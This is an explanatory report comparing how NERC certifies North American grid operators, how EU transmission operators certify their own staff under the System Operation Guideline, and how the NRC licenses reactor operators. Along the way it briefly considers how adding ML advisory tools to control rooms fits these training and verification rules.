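# Operator certification and licensing in European grids, nuclear plants and NERC's system, and what they imply for AI in grid control

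## What do grid and reactor operators do, and why are they tested?

A grid operator runs an electricity transmission system in real time from a control room. A reactor operator is licensed to manipulate the controls of a nuclear reactor. Both must pass a formal assessment before working unsupervised, but different bodies run the assessments. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) certifies grid operators in North America. It is a not-for-profit organisation that writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and the generators connected to it. In the European Union, each transmission system operator (TSO), which is a company rather than a person, certifies its own staff under common EU rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, examines and licenses reactor operators individually.

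All three systems developed around control rooms where people make the important decisions and engineers can specify in advance what the automatic equipment will do. Machine learning (ML) is software whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules, so it matches this description less closely. How much this matters depends on what grid and reactor operators do, and on how much of the work equipment already does alone.

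### The grid operator's shift

The grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. The power then flows along every available path, and nobody can steer it with a valve as a gas company would, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Grid operators watch the flow on each line and transformer, because a heavily loaded line heats up, sags and may touch a tree. They also watch voltage, which has to stay within a set band across the network, and frequency, which is nominally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency reflects the speed at which the connected generators turn together, and it falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply.

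In *Electricity never stops flowing*, Ferraro describes a night shift at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission system operator. One specialist watches the whole extra-high-voltage grid and orders redispatch, telling power plants to change their output so that a line does not overload. Another keeps generation and consumption in balance. A third manages switching. Requests to take a line out of service arrive four weeks ahead, and the team prepares a switching order. The engineers on the pylons trust the control room to have checked that the line is dead. A Swissgrid specialist told Ferraro that redispatch happened about once a year two decades ago and now happens several times a day, mainly because solar and wind output fluctuates.

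North American control rooms work similarly. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, found that people still perform most control actions there, coordinating by voice with field crews and other control centres. When a problem arises, operators first try measures that cost nothing, such as switching a line or a capacitor (a device that raises local voltage). If those fail, they redispatch generators, which costs money. Operators also see customer load as "just a tool", in Anderson and colleagues' words, but they use load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the system, only as a last resort.

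The same researchers note that American grid operators rarely enter the job through an engineering degree. Many worked on lines and in substations, and others ran reactors or shipboard power systems in the navy. Experienced operators tend to decide by recognizing a pattern on their screens that they have seen before. They think of one plausible response, run through it mentally, and consider another only if the first looks inadequate. Operators also use written procedures and checklists, particularly for rare and complicated jobs such as restoring the network after a blackout.

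### The reactor operator's shift

A reactor operator's central task is controlling reactivity, the measure of whether the chain reaction in the core is growing, steady or dying away. *Operators' Licenses*, the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "controls" as the mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects reactivity or power level. A senior operator may work those controls and also direct other licensed operators.

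According to the US Department of Labor's occupational profile, O*NET OnLine's *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators*, reactor operators position control rods, regulate coolant temperature, follow set procedures for start-up and shutdown, check gauges, log test results and isolate equipment so that others can repair it safely. When something abnormal occurs, they diagnose the cause and take or recommend corrective action. Of the workers surveyed, 82% called the consequences of an error extremely serious, and the most common description of their freedom to make decisions was "limited".

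Most American reactors run near constant output for one to two years between refuelling stops, so operators spend much of a shift monitoring the plant. Examiners most need to see how an operator handles a serious fault, a skill the operator may seldom use outside a simulator. Grid operators face a milder version of the same problem. They intervene daily, but the specialist Ferraro interviewed had never, in a long career, met a situation that exhausted all the available measures.

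### Layers of control

On the grid and in nuclear plants, some events happen too fast for people to respond, so automatic protection acts first. Grid relays measure current and voltage, and when they detect a fault they "trip" a circuit breaker, which disconnects the damaged section in a fraction of a second. Many relays then reconnect the line automatically after a short delay, in case the cause was temporary, such as lightning.

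A separate set of layers deals with frequency. When a large generator fails, the spinning mass of the remaining machines releases some of its energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which work like a car's cruise control, sense the drop and raise each generator's output within milliseconds to seconds. They stop the fall, but slower controls are needed to bring frequency back to normal. The table compares the periods in NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) with the deadlines for European reserves in *Balancing services*, published by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The rows match only approximately.

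| Layer | North America | Europe | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | no deadline | Physics of rotating machines |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | fully available within 30 seconds | Each generator's own frequency measurement |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | within 5 minutes | A central controller, with manual adjustments in North America |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | within 15 minutes | Mainly a grid operator's decision |

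Secondary control provides the standard grid example of closed-loop control, meaning software or hardware that measures and acts without waiting for a person. In North America it goes by the name of automatic generation control (AGC). Every few seconds the software collects measurements and computes an area control error (ACE), which expresses how far one company's area is from meeting its obligations to the shared system:

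ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

Here NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net flows out of the area in megawatts, F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequencies, and I_ME corrects for meter error. B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that sets how much help the area must provide when frequency drifts. In NERC's example, B is −50, the area is importing 310 MW instead of the scheduled 300 MW, and frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. With no meter error, ACE is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. AGC sends signals to generators to close such gaps. The grid operator supervises this process without approving each signal.

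Decision support is software that provides advice to a person, who then decides and acts. The main example in grid control rooms is real-time contingency analysis. It checks the grid against the N-1 criterion, a basic operating rule that the system must always be able to survive the loss of its most important single line, transformer or generator. The program starts from an estimate of the grid's present state, simulates the loss of one element, recalculates the flows and voltages, flags any limit the loss would break, and repeats the process for the next element. In the western North American grid, a single run may cover more than 9,000 cases. NERC requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and most companies run one every five minutes.

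Anderson and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a simulated network. One of three parallel lines is out of service, and the other two are each carrying about 70% of their limit. An operator can estimate mentally that losing one would push the other to about 140%. The software calculates a load 34.8% above the limit, close to the estimate, and the operator then chooses a remedy. If the calculation fails to produce an answer, the operator usually telephones an engineer to find out whether the model is wrong or the grid is close to voltage collapse. After losing a major element, operators generally have no more than 30 minutes to make the system secure against the next loss, and for the most dangerous limit violations they have 15.

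Reactors have comparable layers. A protection system automatically shuts down the chain reaction when a measurement such as pressure or neutron level crosses a preset limit. Ordinary controllers hold quantities such as coolant pressure and water level near their targets, and ACT, an American testing organisation, lists monitoring the automatic control systems as part of the operator's job. Operators also choose and follow the procedure that fits the event, check that the automatic actions happened, and keep the fuel cooled, because it still produces heat after the chain reaction stops.

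### Training, certification, licence and authorisation

Four terms are easy to confuse, partly because one person may need all four things. Training is instruction and practice, and completing it gives no legal status in itself. Certification is a formal finding that a person is competent for a task. NERC describes its certification as a way to ensure that employers have operators who meet minimum qualifications. In the EU, the TSO that employs the person makes the finding.

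A licence is the state's permission to do work that is otherwise forbidden. In the United States, nobody may act as a reactor operator without one, apart from narrow exceptions such as trainees working under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. An employer's authorisation is narrower. It is the company's decision that a particular person may work a particular desk on a particular shift.

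In practice, a certificate and a licence differ in who violates the rules when an unqualified person takes the controls. NERC's standards bind companies, so a company that staffs its control room with uncertified people violates them. The NRC's licence also binds the individual, who must follow the agency's rules and orders as a condition of holding it. In Europe, certification and authorisation are closely related because the same company issues both.

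### Who answers to whom

For decades American utilities followed NERC's operating rules voluntarily. After the blackout of August 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. NERC writes the standards. FERC must approve them before they apply in the United States and may order NERC to develop new ones. Under NERC's oversight and FERC's review, six regional entities audit, spot-check and investigate the utilities and other companies that own or run parts of the grid. These companies employ grid operators. In real time, a separate chain of command applies, in which the highest authority is the reliability coordinator, an organisation that monitors a whole region. The companies running local transmission must comply with its directives.

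Europe has no counterpart to NERC's individual certificate. The common rules are in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*, known as the System Operation Guideline. National regulators oversee the transmission system operators (TSOs). When those regulators must agree on common methods but cannot, the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) decides. Regional coordination centres (RCCs) calculate and propose actions for several TSOs but do not operate the network. The guideline kept each TSO responsible for security in its own area and let it decide whether to follow regional recommendations, though a 2019 regulation has since limited that freedom.

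The nuclear chain is shorter because the NRC licenses both the plant and its operators. The company that holds the plant's licence, known as the facility licensee, trains candidates, asks the NRC to examine them and certifies that they are ready. The NRC then decides whether to license them. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* explains that the licence is valid only at the facility where the operator trained and took the tests. Reactor operators therefore answer to their employer and, separately, to the federal government. Some of this may change, because the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* proposes to amend the operator licensing rules.

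### Why the hazards lead to different tests

A reactor holds a large quantity of radioactive material, and a release can drift a long way. The equipment that prevents a release and the people who must act are at a single site, under a single facility licensee. That favours a test of whether a candidate can run that particular plant, conducted by an authority that can refuse a licence. The NRC's rules describe the concern as operator errors that endanger public health and safety.

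A failure at one grid company can spread to its neighbours. The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, where power lines sagged into overgrown trees while the control room's alarm system was out of order. Operators spent about an hour and a half trying to understand what was happening. The failure then cascaded through eight states and Ontario, cutting off power to an estimated 50 million people. Investigators blamed "trees, tools, and training", and according to FERC, operators had not been adequately trained to respond once they recognised the trouble. The case for a common minimum standard is fairly direct, because a well-run utility cannot protect itself from a badly prepared neighbour.

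The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows a limit of testing operators. Early figures from EPRI (2025), a US power research institute, show that generators totalling 2.2 gigawatts tripped in southern Spain within 20 seconds. Four seconds later, frequency had fallen to 48 hertz and the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected. No operator, however well qualified, could have diagnosed and stopped that final sequence. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, summarises the expert panel's findings, which include gaps in voltage control, differing practices for regulating voltage, and rapid disconnections of generators. Human skill could matter before the collapse, in how operators managed voltage and prepared the system, and afterwards, during restoration, which took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain according to the trade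 publication Digital Substation.

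## How does NERC certify grid operators in North America?

NERC and the operator's employer share responsibility for qualifying a grid operator. NERC runs a common examination on how an interconnected grid works and what the reliability standards require, and gives a personal certificate to those who pass. The employer must then train the operator on its own network, procedures and tools, under a separate standard that auditors enforce.

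### Which desks need a certified operator

NERC's standard PER-003-2, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, sets the staffing rule for reliability coordinators, balancing authorities (companies that keep generation and demand matched within an area), and the companies that run transmission networks, which NERC calls Transmission Operators. Each company must fill every real-time position that involves reliability-related tasks with someone who holds a valid certificate of the right type.

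| Position | Areas of competency | Certificates that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordination | Balancing; transmission; emergencies; system operations; protection and control; voltage and reactive power; interchange; coordination across the interconnection | Reliability Operator |
| Transmission | Transmission; emergencies; system operations; protection and control; voltage and reactive power | Reliability Operator; Balancing, Interchange and Transmission Operator; Transmission Operator |
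| Balancing | Balancing; emergencies; system operations; interchange | Reliability Operator; Balancing, Interchange and Transmission Operator; Balancing and Interchange Operator |

Interchange means scheduled transfers of power between areas, and reactive power is the part of the power flow that supports voltage. The Reliability Operator certificate qualifies its holder for all three positions, so a company that rotates operators between desks has a reason to have them take the broadest exam.

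An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for how the tasks are performed. Trainees can therefore practise on the live system, but a certified colleague cannot supervise them from another room or by telephone. The company must have a certified person present at every covered desk on every shift.

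Auditors check this by reviewing lists of the positions and the operators assigned to them, each certificate number with its expiry date, and the shift schedules or logs. The standard has no lower severity levels, so a company that leaves one position without a properly certified operator commits a violation of the highest severity.

The rule is fairly old. NERC completely rewrote the standard in 2011. The 2018 revision, which FERC approved that November, added only a footnote. Canadian provinces adopt reliability standards through their own processes, and some are still catching up. Alberta's version, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, comes from AESO, the company that runs the province's grid. It contains the same supervision rule but does not take effect until 1 July 2029.

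### The examination

NERC offers four multiple-choice examinations, one for each certificate. Candidates open an account in the certification database, register, pay and book a date, according to Hoke and Curley's *NERC and Personnel Certification Governance Committee Outreach* (2025).

A working group with experts from every region surveys certified operators across the industry about their tasks and turns the answers into a content outline for each examination. Every question must match a task in the outline. NERC hires psychometric consultants, specialists in designing consistent tests, to help a group of certified operators write and maintain the questions. The outlines current in 2024 for all four examinations dated from June 2023, according to NERC's *One-Stop Shop (System Operators Certification and Credential Maintenance Program)*, a list of the programme's documents.

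Surveying operators ties the examination to the work they do in control rooms. It probably also makes the examination slow to cover anything that only a few companies use. A new forecasting or advisory tool would have to become common before it carried much weight in a survey. Even then, a shared examination could test only general principles, because the products differ between control rooms.

The industry also plays a large part in running the programme. The Personnel Certification Governance Committee oversees the programme's policies and reports to NERC's board and president. In 2025 the committee's chair was Michael Hoke, a trainer at PJM, which coordinates the grid across all or part of 13 US states. Industry involvement gives the programme people who know the work, but also lets companies that employ grid operators help shape the test their staff must pass.

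### Keeping the certificate

Operators who complete enough hours of continuing education can renew their certificates every three years without retaking the examination. For many years the requirement has been 200 hours per cycle for the Reliability Operator certificate, 160 for the combined Balancing, Interchange and Transmission certificate, and 140 for either of the narrower ones. These totals must include at least 30 hours on NERC's standards and at least 30 hours involving simulation.

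The hours count only if they come from a NERC-approved course. The training provider, which may be the operator's own employer, uploads them to the database within 60 days.

NERC has traditionally suspended the certificate of an operator who reaches the expiry date without enough hours. The operator then has up to a year to make up the shortfall. If they don't, NERC revokes the certificate and they have to pass the examination again. A suspended certificate isn't valid, so under PER-003-2 the operator can work a covered desk only as a trainee would, beside a certified colleague who takes responsibility.

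Renewal through training suits operators on rotating shifts, because companies can fit courses into the schedule. But operators who certified early in their careers may have taken NERC's only direct test of their knowledge decades ago, and have since shown their competence through approved courses rather than an exam on the current outline.

Some regions add their own certification. PJM has a separate one for people working in its area and lets them keep it by retesting (Hoke, 2026, *DTS Update*). In September 2026, PJM was also revising its transmission examination.

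### The new record system in 2026

NERC recently decided to replace the System Operator Certification and Continuing Education Database, where candidates book examinations, operators track their hours and training providers submit courses. A revised continuing education manual took effect in January 2025, and NERC raised the fees it charges training providers for 2025 and 2026.

Hoke and Curley announced in October 2025 that the new system would start in October 2026. By July 2026 NERC had moved the date to 5 November, and Hoke repeated that date in September. Under the plan, from 26 October to 4 November nobody could take an examination or submit a course for approval.

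NERC's slides for training providers (2026) show the practical risks of moving to new software. Usernames transfer but passwords do not. Providers had to upload the hours from courses delivered between 22 August and 6 September by 21 October, or they would miss the 60-day deadline, which fell during the break between systems. The old database was to remain readable for 90 days so that people could compare records.

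None of this changes who needs a certificate or what the exams cover. Accurate records still matter, because companies use certificate numbers and expiry dates to prove compliance. An operator whose hours were lost in the transfer could appear unqualified.

### What the employer teaches and checks

NERC's standard PER-005-2, *Operations Personnel Training*, which FERC approved in 2014, sets out employers' duties. Each employer uses a documented method to list the reliability-related tasks its operators perform in real time, and reviews the list every calendar year. It then designs and delivers training for those tasks and evaluates the programme annually.

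The company must also verify, at least once, that each operator can perform every task assigned to them. NERC's guidance recommends a measurable or observable standard for each task. In one example, a line or transformer exceeds its operating limit, and the operator has to apply the correct procedure and bring the loading back within normal limits, which an assessor can check on a meter. In another, the operator handles a request to schedule a power transfer and has to make sure that all the transmission rights are assigned, which the assessor marks as correct or incorrect.

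No outside examiner has to be present. A supervisor's check sheet showing the operator's name, the task and the date is acceptable evidence, and auditors may inspect it later. Violations are also graded more leniently than for certificates. A company that has verified at least 90% but not all of its operators commits a moderate violation, and the violation becomes severe only below 70%.

Only some companies must give their operators emergency training on a simulator or another technology that replicates the behaviour of the grid. These are companies that control equipment with an interconnection reliability operating limit, a limit whose violation could lead to instability or cascading failures, and companies with protection systems or operating guides for dealing with such violations. The simulator does not have to reproduce the company's own control room.

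An earlier version of the standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training. NERC removed the minimum, reasoning that each company's analysis of its tasks would establish the right amount and that a fixed number might only add repetition. This is reasonable when a company analyses its needs carefully, but the old minimum gave some protection when a company did not, and the new version depends on auditors noticing a weak analysis.

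PER-005-2 also covers people who do not need a NERC certificate. Many transmission owners have local control centres whose staff operate equipment under the supervision of a larger company. FERC insisted on formal training for these staff because they control a significant part of the grid and must understand the instructions they carry out. They go through the same task lists and verification as certified operators.

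The requirements are lighter for dispatchers who turn grid instructions into orders for several power plants, and for support staff who plan outages or calculate operating limits. Their employers must train them in how their work affects the grid or the operators' real-time tasks, but do not have to verify their performance of each task. Certified operators rely on limits and studies prepared by these support staff, whom NERC has not examined.

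### What the examination cannot show

A multiple-choice exam can test whether someone understands why voltage falls on a heavily loaded line, or knows which standard applies after the loss of a generator, but not whether they can find the right display quickly on a particular control system, know which local substation tends to cause trouble, or give clear instructions to a field crew by telephone. It also cannot easily measure the pattern recognition that Anderson and colleagues found experienced operators rely on.

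NERC deliberately leaves these skills to the employer, so a certified operator who moves to another company keeps the certificate but still has to learn the new company's tasks.

The arrangement is weakest when the tools change but the task stays the same. A company has six months to verify its operators on a new or modified task, so they can perform it during that time before anyone formally checks their ability. Replacing a tool may not trigger this requirement. NERC's example of a task, bringing an overloaded line back within its limits, does not mention software. If a company installed a program that recommended the remedy, the task's wording could stay the same, even though the operator would now also need to judge when the recommendation was wrong. Whether this counts as a modification depends on the company's own method for drawing up its task list.

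NERC does not require operators to requalify when their company replaces its control system, but a separate review partly covers this gap. NERC also certifies companies, and a company must undergo a further review after a material change that may affect its real-time operations. *Organization Certification*, from MRO, the regional entity for much of the central United States and Canada, lists the most common triggers as replacing the main control system, relocating a control centre and changing the area that a company operates. Adding an advisory program to an existing system is not one of these common triggers. In that case, the main safeguard is the employer's own decision to update its task list and training.

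## How does the EU System Operation Guideline train and certify grid operators?

Each European TSO trains, assesses and certifies its own grid operators, who do not sit a common examination. In the United States, NERC and employers share this work. Articles 58 to 63 of the European Commission's System Operation Guideline set out in some detail what training has to cover, but leave each TSO to decide how well an operator has to perform.

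The Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER) included recommendations on training and certifying TSO staff in its *Guidelines of Good Practice for Operational Security in Electricity* (2008). ACER later wrote a framework for binding rules. The European Commission's *Mandate for starting the work on system operation network codes in electricity* (2012) then gave ENTSO-E, the TSOs' own association, a year to draft the operational security code, which became part of the guideline. The TSOs therefore helped to write the rules under which they certify their staff. According to the preamble of the Commission's final regulation, the training rules formalise best practices that TSOs already followed and ensure that all of them meet minimum standards.

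### What the training has to cover

Article 58 divides staff into three groups. Grid operators ("employees in charge of real-time operation") need an initial training programme that leads to certification and a rolling programme afterwards. Staff who plan operations in advance and staff in charge of balancing need training too, but the TSO does not have to certify them. Each TSO had to adopt its programmes by March 2019, 18 months after the regulation entered into force.

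The guideline lists 13 components for grid operators' training programmes. Several cover technical subjects, such as network equipment, power engineering, control-room systems and processes, and planning tools. Others concern the electricity market and EU law. Operators also learn how to keep people and equipment safe, including nuclear equipment, and how to work with neighbouring TSOs. Where appropriate, they train jointly with distribution companies and with large grid users such as power stations.

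The programme must cover operation in all five "system states" that the guideline defines. In the normal state, the grid is within its safety limits and would stay there after any failure on the TSO's list, given the available remedies. In the alert state, it is still within its limits, but the remedies would not be enough for at least one listed failure. The emergency state begins when the grid breaches a limit. In the blackout state, part or all of the transmission system has stopped operating, and the restoration state covers the work of bringing it back.

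Whether a grid is in the normal or alert state depends on what the operator can do in time. In the example from Anderson and colleagues, two parallel lines each carried about 70% of their limit, and losing one would have overloaded the other. Under the European definitions, that grid would be in the normal state if the operator had an adequate remedy, such as redispatching generators, and in the alert state otherwise. An operator who overestimates the remedies will think the system is safer than it is.

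Grid operators also need training in "behavioural skills", especially managing stress, acting in critical situations, responsibility and motivation. NERC's competency areas include emergencies but list nothing similar to these skills. However, the guideline does not require TSOs to assess them, so a TSO could teach stress management on a simulator and then certify the operator based on a written exam.

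The minimum for the other two groups is much shorter. Planning staff need six of the 13 components, and balancing staff need only three: the systems and processes they work with, the EU electricity market and the relevant EU codes. The guideline does not require staff who only balance the system to study emergencies or restoration, but a TSO can add both topics by treating its balancing specialists as real-time staff. NERC is stricter, since its competencies for balancing desks include emergencies.

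### Simulators and trainers

Grid operators train partly on the job, under an experienced colleague, and partly offline. Under Article 59, offline training must take place in a simulated control room. It must use a comprehensive model of the TSO's own network, with data from at least its observability area (the parts of neighbouring and lower-voltage networks that the TSO monitors in real time). This wider model lets trainees practise dealing with a fault in one country that overloads a line in another. Where relevant, the training must also simulate the actions of other TSOs, distribution companies and large grid users, unless they take part themselves.

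The European rule is in one respect more demanding than NERC's. It applies to every TSO and specifies a model of the TSO's own grid, while NERC requires emergency training on a simulator or similar technology only from certain companies. But the guideline sets no minimum hours, whereas NERC-certified operators need at least 30 hours involving simulation in each three-year cycle. The guideline also lets each TSO choose a level of modelling detail "appropriate to the tasks being trained for".

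Article 60 leaves many of the remaining choices to a training coordinator. This person designs and updates the programmes, decides what qualifications trainees need and how to select them, and determines the processes for certifying operators and extending their certificates. The article sets no qualifications for the coordinator, but it requires on-the-job trainers to have an appropriate amount of operational experience since their own certification. The TSO keeps a register of these trainers and reviews their ability to teach when it decides whether to extend their certificates.

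One coordinator can therefore design both the training and the process that tests its results. This helps keep the two consistent, but a subject the coordinator overlooks will probably be missing from both.

### How a TSO certifies its own operators

Under Article 61, a person may become a grid operator only after training, and after a "nominated representative" of their own TSO has certified them for the tasks concerned. Until then they may not work unsupervised in the control room. The TSO chooses the representative, and Articles 58 to 63 do not require this person to be independent of the trainee's managers or to have worked as a grid operator.

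The TSO must base the certificate on a formal assessment. Article 61 lists an oral exam, a written exam and a practical assessment, joined by "and/or", so a TSO may certify an operator after only one of them, such as a practical session on the simulator, or require all three.

The article also calls for success criteria set in advance, but it is unclear whether they apply to every kind of assessment or only to the practical one. If they apply only to the practical one, an examiner could conduct an oral exam without first writing down what counts as a good answer. The TSO would still need to have defined a level of competence, because Article 61 requires one as part of the certification process.

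This freedom is an advantage over NERC's multiple-choice examination, because a European TSO can make its certificate depend on the practical skills that NERC leaves employers to check separately. But the guideline does not require a practical test, so a European certificate alone does not show that anyone has watched the operator handle a fault.

Each TSO sets how long its certificates last, up to five years. It may then extend them using its own criteria, which may include whether the operator has followed the continuous training programme and has enough practical experience. The guideline requires neither criterion and does not limit the number of extensions. An operator could therefore pass one assessment and work until retirement without another. This is also possible under NERC's system, but NERC fixes the hours of training needed for renewal.

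The TSO must keep a copy of each operator's certificate and assessment results, and record how long the certificate is valid. The national regulator may request the examination records. Records of a written exam show the questions and the candidate's answers, but records of an oral exam might contain little more than a mark and a signature. The regulator could then confirm that the operator passed but would learn little about how hard the exam was.

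Article 61 contains no pass mark, no limit on the number of attempts, no procedure for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, and no right of appeal for an operator who fails.

### English and joint training with neighbours

Operators at neighbouring TSOs speak English to each other unless the companies agree otherwise. Article 62 requires each TSO to train its operators until they have "sufficient skills" in the agreed languages. There is no common language test, so the TSO again decides what is sufficient. Training in cross-border cooperation between control rooms must also be in English unless otherwise specified, which gives operators some practice with the technical vocabulary before an emergency.

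Article 63 requires each TSO to organise regular training sessions with its neighbours. Operators learn the characteristics of neighbouring networks and the coordinated actions required in each system state. The TSOs decide together how often to train and what to cover, depending on how strongly their systems affect each other, and may use workshops or joint simulator sessions. They must also exchange experience from real-time operation, including by visiting each other's control rooms.

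Each TSO must train with other TSOs at least once a year on managing cross-border problems in real time. This duty falls on the company, not the individual operator, so a TSO that sends four operators to a workshop every spring meets the minimum even if a colleague on another shift has not attended for years. Article 58 partly compensates by requiring every operator's initial training to include lessons from the joint sessions. Operators who certified long ago depend on the rolling programme for newer lessons.

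The European rules address the problem of one company's failure spreading to its neighbours most directly through joint training. Under the guideline, neighbouring operators work through the same situations together. NERC addresses the problem with a common examination, which ensures that operators on both sides of a boundary share some basic knowledge. Joint training probably teaches operators more about the border they share, but it does less to establish that each of them is competent.

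### What each TSO decides

| Matter | What the guideline fixes | What the TSO decides |
|---|---|---|
| Content of training | 13 components for grid operators | Depth, hours and frequency |
| Simulation | A simulated control room and a model of the TSO's own and nearby networks | Level of detail and time spent |
| Assessment | A formal oral, written or practical test | Form, questions and standard for passing |
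| Examiner | A representative of the TSO | Who it is and what qualifications they need |
| Validity | Five years at most before any extension | A shorter period, and the criteria for extending it |
| Joint training | At least one session a year with other TSOs | Further sessions, content and format, agreed with neighbours |

Very different schemes could satisfy these rules. Suppose one TSO gives new operators a single oral exam and extends their certificates every five years if they have attended their courses. Another gives a written exam, then several days of simulator tests, and repeats both every two years. Both companies comply, and their operators hold certificates under Article 61, provided the training covers the required content.

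*Real time operators training* (Moroni, Allella and colleagues, 2019) describes how Terna, the Italian TSO, put the guideline into practice. Terna has an initial programme, a rolling programme and a common programme that involves neighbouring TSOs, distribution companies and others. It has installed its own training simulator. Training continues throughout an operator's career, and Terna adapts the content to each operator's role. This role-specific content fits the wording of Article 61, under which a TSO certifies people for particular tasks rather than for control room work in general.

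After a large outage on 4 July 2025, Czech network companies held an exercise simulating an extensive blackout and plan to repeat it regularly, according to the Czech energy regulator ERÚ (2026). The guideline already required training in emergencies and restoration, but it left the scale and frequency of such exercises to the companies.

Neither example shows how difficult the assessments are. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the guideline does not require TSOs to publish their exams, pass rates or required levels of competence. European practice may vary widely, and it is equally possible that most TSOs go well beyond the minimum, as the preamble's reference to existing best practices would suggest.

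### Do regulators check?

Regulators can ask a TSO for its examination records and the scope and details of its training programmes, but Articles 58 to 63 do not require them to. A TSO also does not need a regulator's approval before using a programme or an exam. In North America, by contrast, auditors routinely compare certificates with shift schedules.

There is little public evidence of how often European regulators use these powers. In its 2024 monitoring, ACER found major delays in putting detailed EU electricity rules into effect, including rules on system operation, and it has since called for stronger monitoring and enforcement. Those findings did not concern training, but if regulators struggle to enforce detailed rules on time, they may not regularly inspect training records, which they see only on request.

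Scrutiny is much closer after a serious incident. The expert panel on the Czech outage had 17 members from TSOs, national regulators and ACER, and its chairman came from a TSO that the incident had not affected. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line, and generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly. A couple of minutes after the line tripped, the loss of generation was causing growing overloads. That was enough time for an operator's preparation to matter, unlike the final seconds of the Iberian blackout earlier in 2025.

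ENTSO-E also follows up on such panels' recommendations. In June 2026 its system operations committee approved a plan to carry out the recommendations from two other 2025 incidents, including the Iberian blackout, according to the minutes of its *91st System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026). Such reviews can uncover weak training, but only after an incident has exposed it, and the Czech report appeared almost a year after the event.

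### Should employers certify their own operators?

The best argument for the European arrangement is that the TSO knows what its operators need to know. Its examiners can ask about a particular substation, a border that often causes problems, or the quirks of the control software. When the network changes, the TSO can change the test without waiting for a national or European body to agree on new questions. It also sees how operators perform on ordinary shifts, which an outside examiner does not. And since the TSO is responsible for security in its own area, it has good reason not to let incompetent people operate the grid.

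Public licensing can also make staff harder to find. The EU has had this problem with air traffic controllers, whose licences and certificates must meet detailed EU requirements. The preamble to a later amendment, available on EUR-Lex, gives controllers' limited flexibility and availability as a reason for changing the licensing and qualification rules. A TSO with a small control room could face similar difficulties if it had to wait for an outside body to examine each new operator.

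However, the TSO is assessing candidates it trained itself. It has spent months or years training each one and has shifts to fill. When a candidate narrowly fails, the company immediately pays for overtime and further training. Passing someone who is not ready may never cause harm, because serious disturbances are rare. If one does occur, customers and neighbouring TSOs will bear much of the damage. Under these conditions, even honest examiners can let standards slip by giving familiar colleagues the benefit of the doubt too often.

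EU law does not rely on self-certification for every safety-related job. *Directive 2007/59/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2007), on train drivers, gives tasks to public authorities as well as to railway companies and training centres. Within the electricity sector, ACER (2022) approved a common method for certifying RCC staff, but it does not cover TSO staff. Coreso (2026), one of the RCCs, reports that it has certified all its operators.

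The need for local knowledge justifies having the TSO write and conduct much of the assessment, but it does not explain why outsiders should so rarely need to look at it. Each year, a regulator could ask for a sample of examination records and the standard that the examiners applied. This would not require a change to Article 61 or delay anyone's certification, and it would start to show how much practice differs between countries. It would work better if TSOs also kept fuller records of oral and practical tests than the guideline requires.

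### Keeping the training and the rules up to date

Under Article 58(8), each TSO must review its training programmes "at least annually or following significant system changes". It must update them to reflect changes in operating conditions, market rules, the network and system characteristics, with a particular focus on new technologies, changing generation and demand patterns, and market developments.

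The phrase "new technologies" could mean only grid equipment, such as batteries, or also control-room tools. The broader reading seems better, because the programmes must already cover the systems operators use on the job, which could include an ML tool. It is less clear whether installing new software counts as a "significant system change" that calls for an immediate review. If a TSO decides that it does not, the annual review should still cover the software.

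Article 58(8) requires the TSO to update its training programme, but it does not require a new assessment when the training changes. An operator with four years left on a certificate keeps it, and nobody has to check that they have learned the new material. The guideline has no equivalent of NERC's six-month deadline for verifying that operators can perform a new or modified task. Article 56, as it appears in ACER's *Amended SO Regulation* (2025), does something similar for physical equipment by requiring TSOs to build the results of relevant operational tests into both training and certification.

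ACER published that text in March 2025 as part of a proposal on demand response, in which customers adjust their consumption to help the grid. Its amendments leave the wording of Articles 58 to 63 as it was in 2017. ACER even kept a reference to a 2009 regulation that the EU has since replaced. The latest consolidated version of the guideline dates from March 2021.

Two other revisions were under way in 2026. The minutes of ENTSO-E's *89th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026), held in February, mention a Commission amendment linked to new rules on allocating cross-border transmission capacity, and preparations for a broader revision called System Operation Guideline 2.0. According to ENTSO-E's *90th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026), ACER asked for a stakeholder workshop on the broader revision, and ENTSO-E planned to send ACER a second version of its own paper in June. By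 the committee's June meeting, ENTSO-E had also discussed this revision with ACER and the association of European distribution companies. None of the three sets of minutes mentions changes to training or certification, though a revision this broad could still reopen both.

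## When may a European grid company decline what a regional coordination centre proposes?

In 2017, recital 7 of the European Commission's System Operation Guideline left each transmission system operator (TSO) responsible for its own area's security and free to decline any regional recommendation. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/943, a TSO may still decline most proposals if it justifies its decision. But it must comply with those on cross-border capacity and security analysis unless doing so would breach one of its own operational security limits, such as the maximum current on a line.

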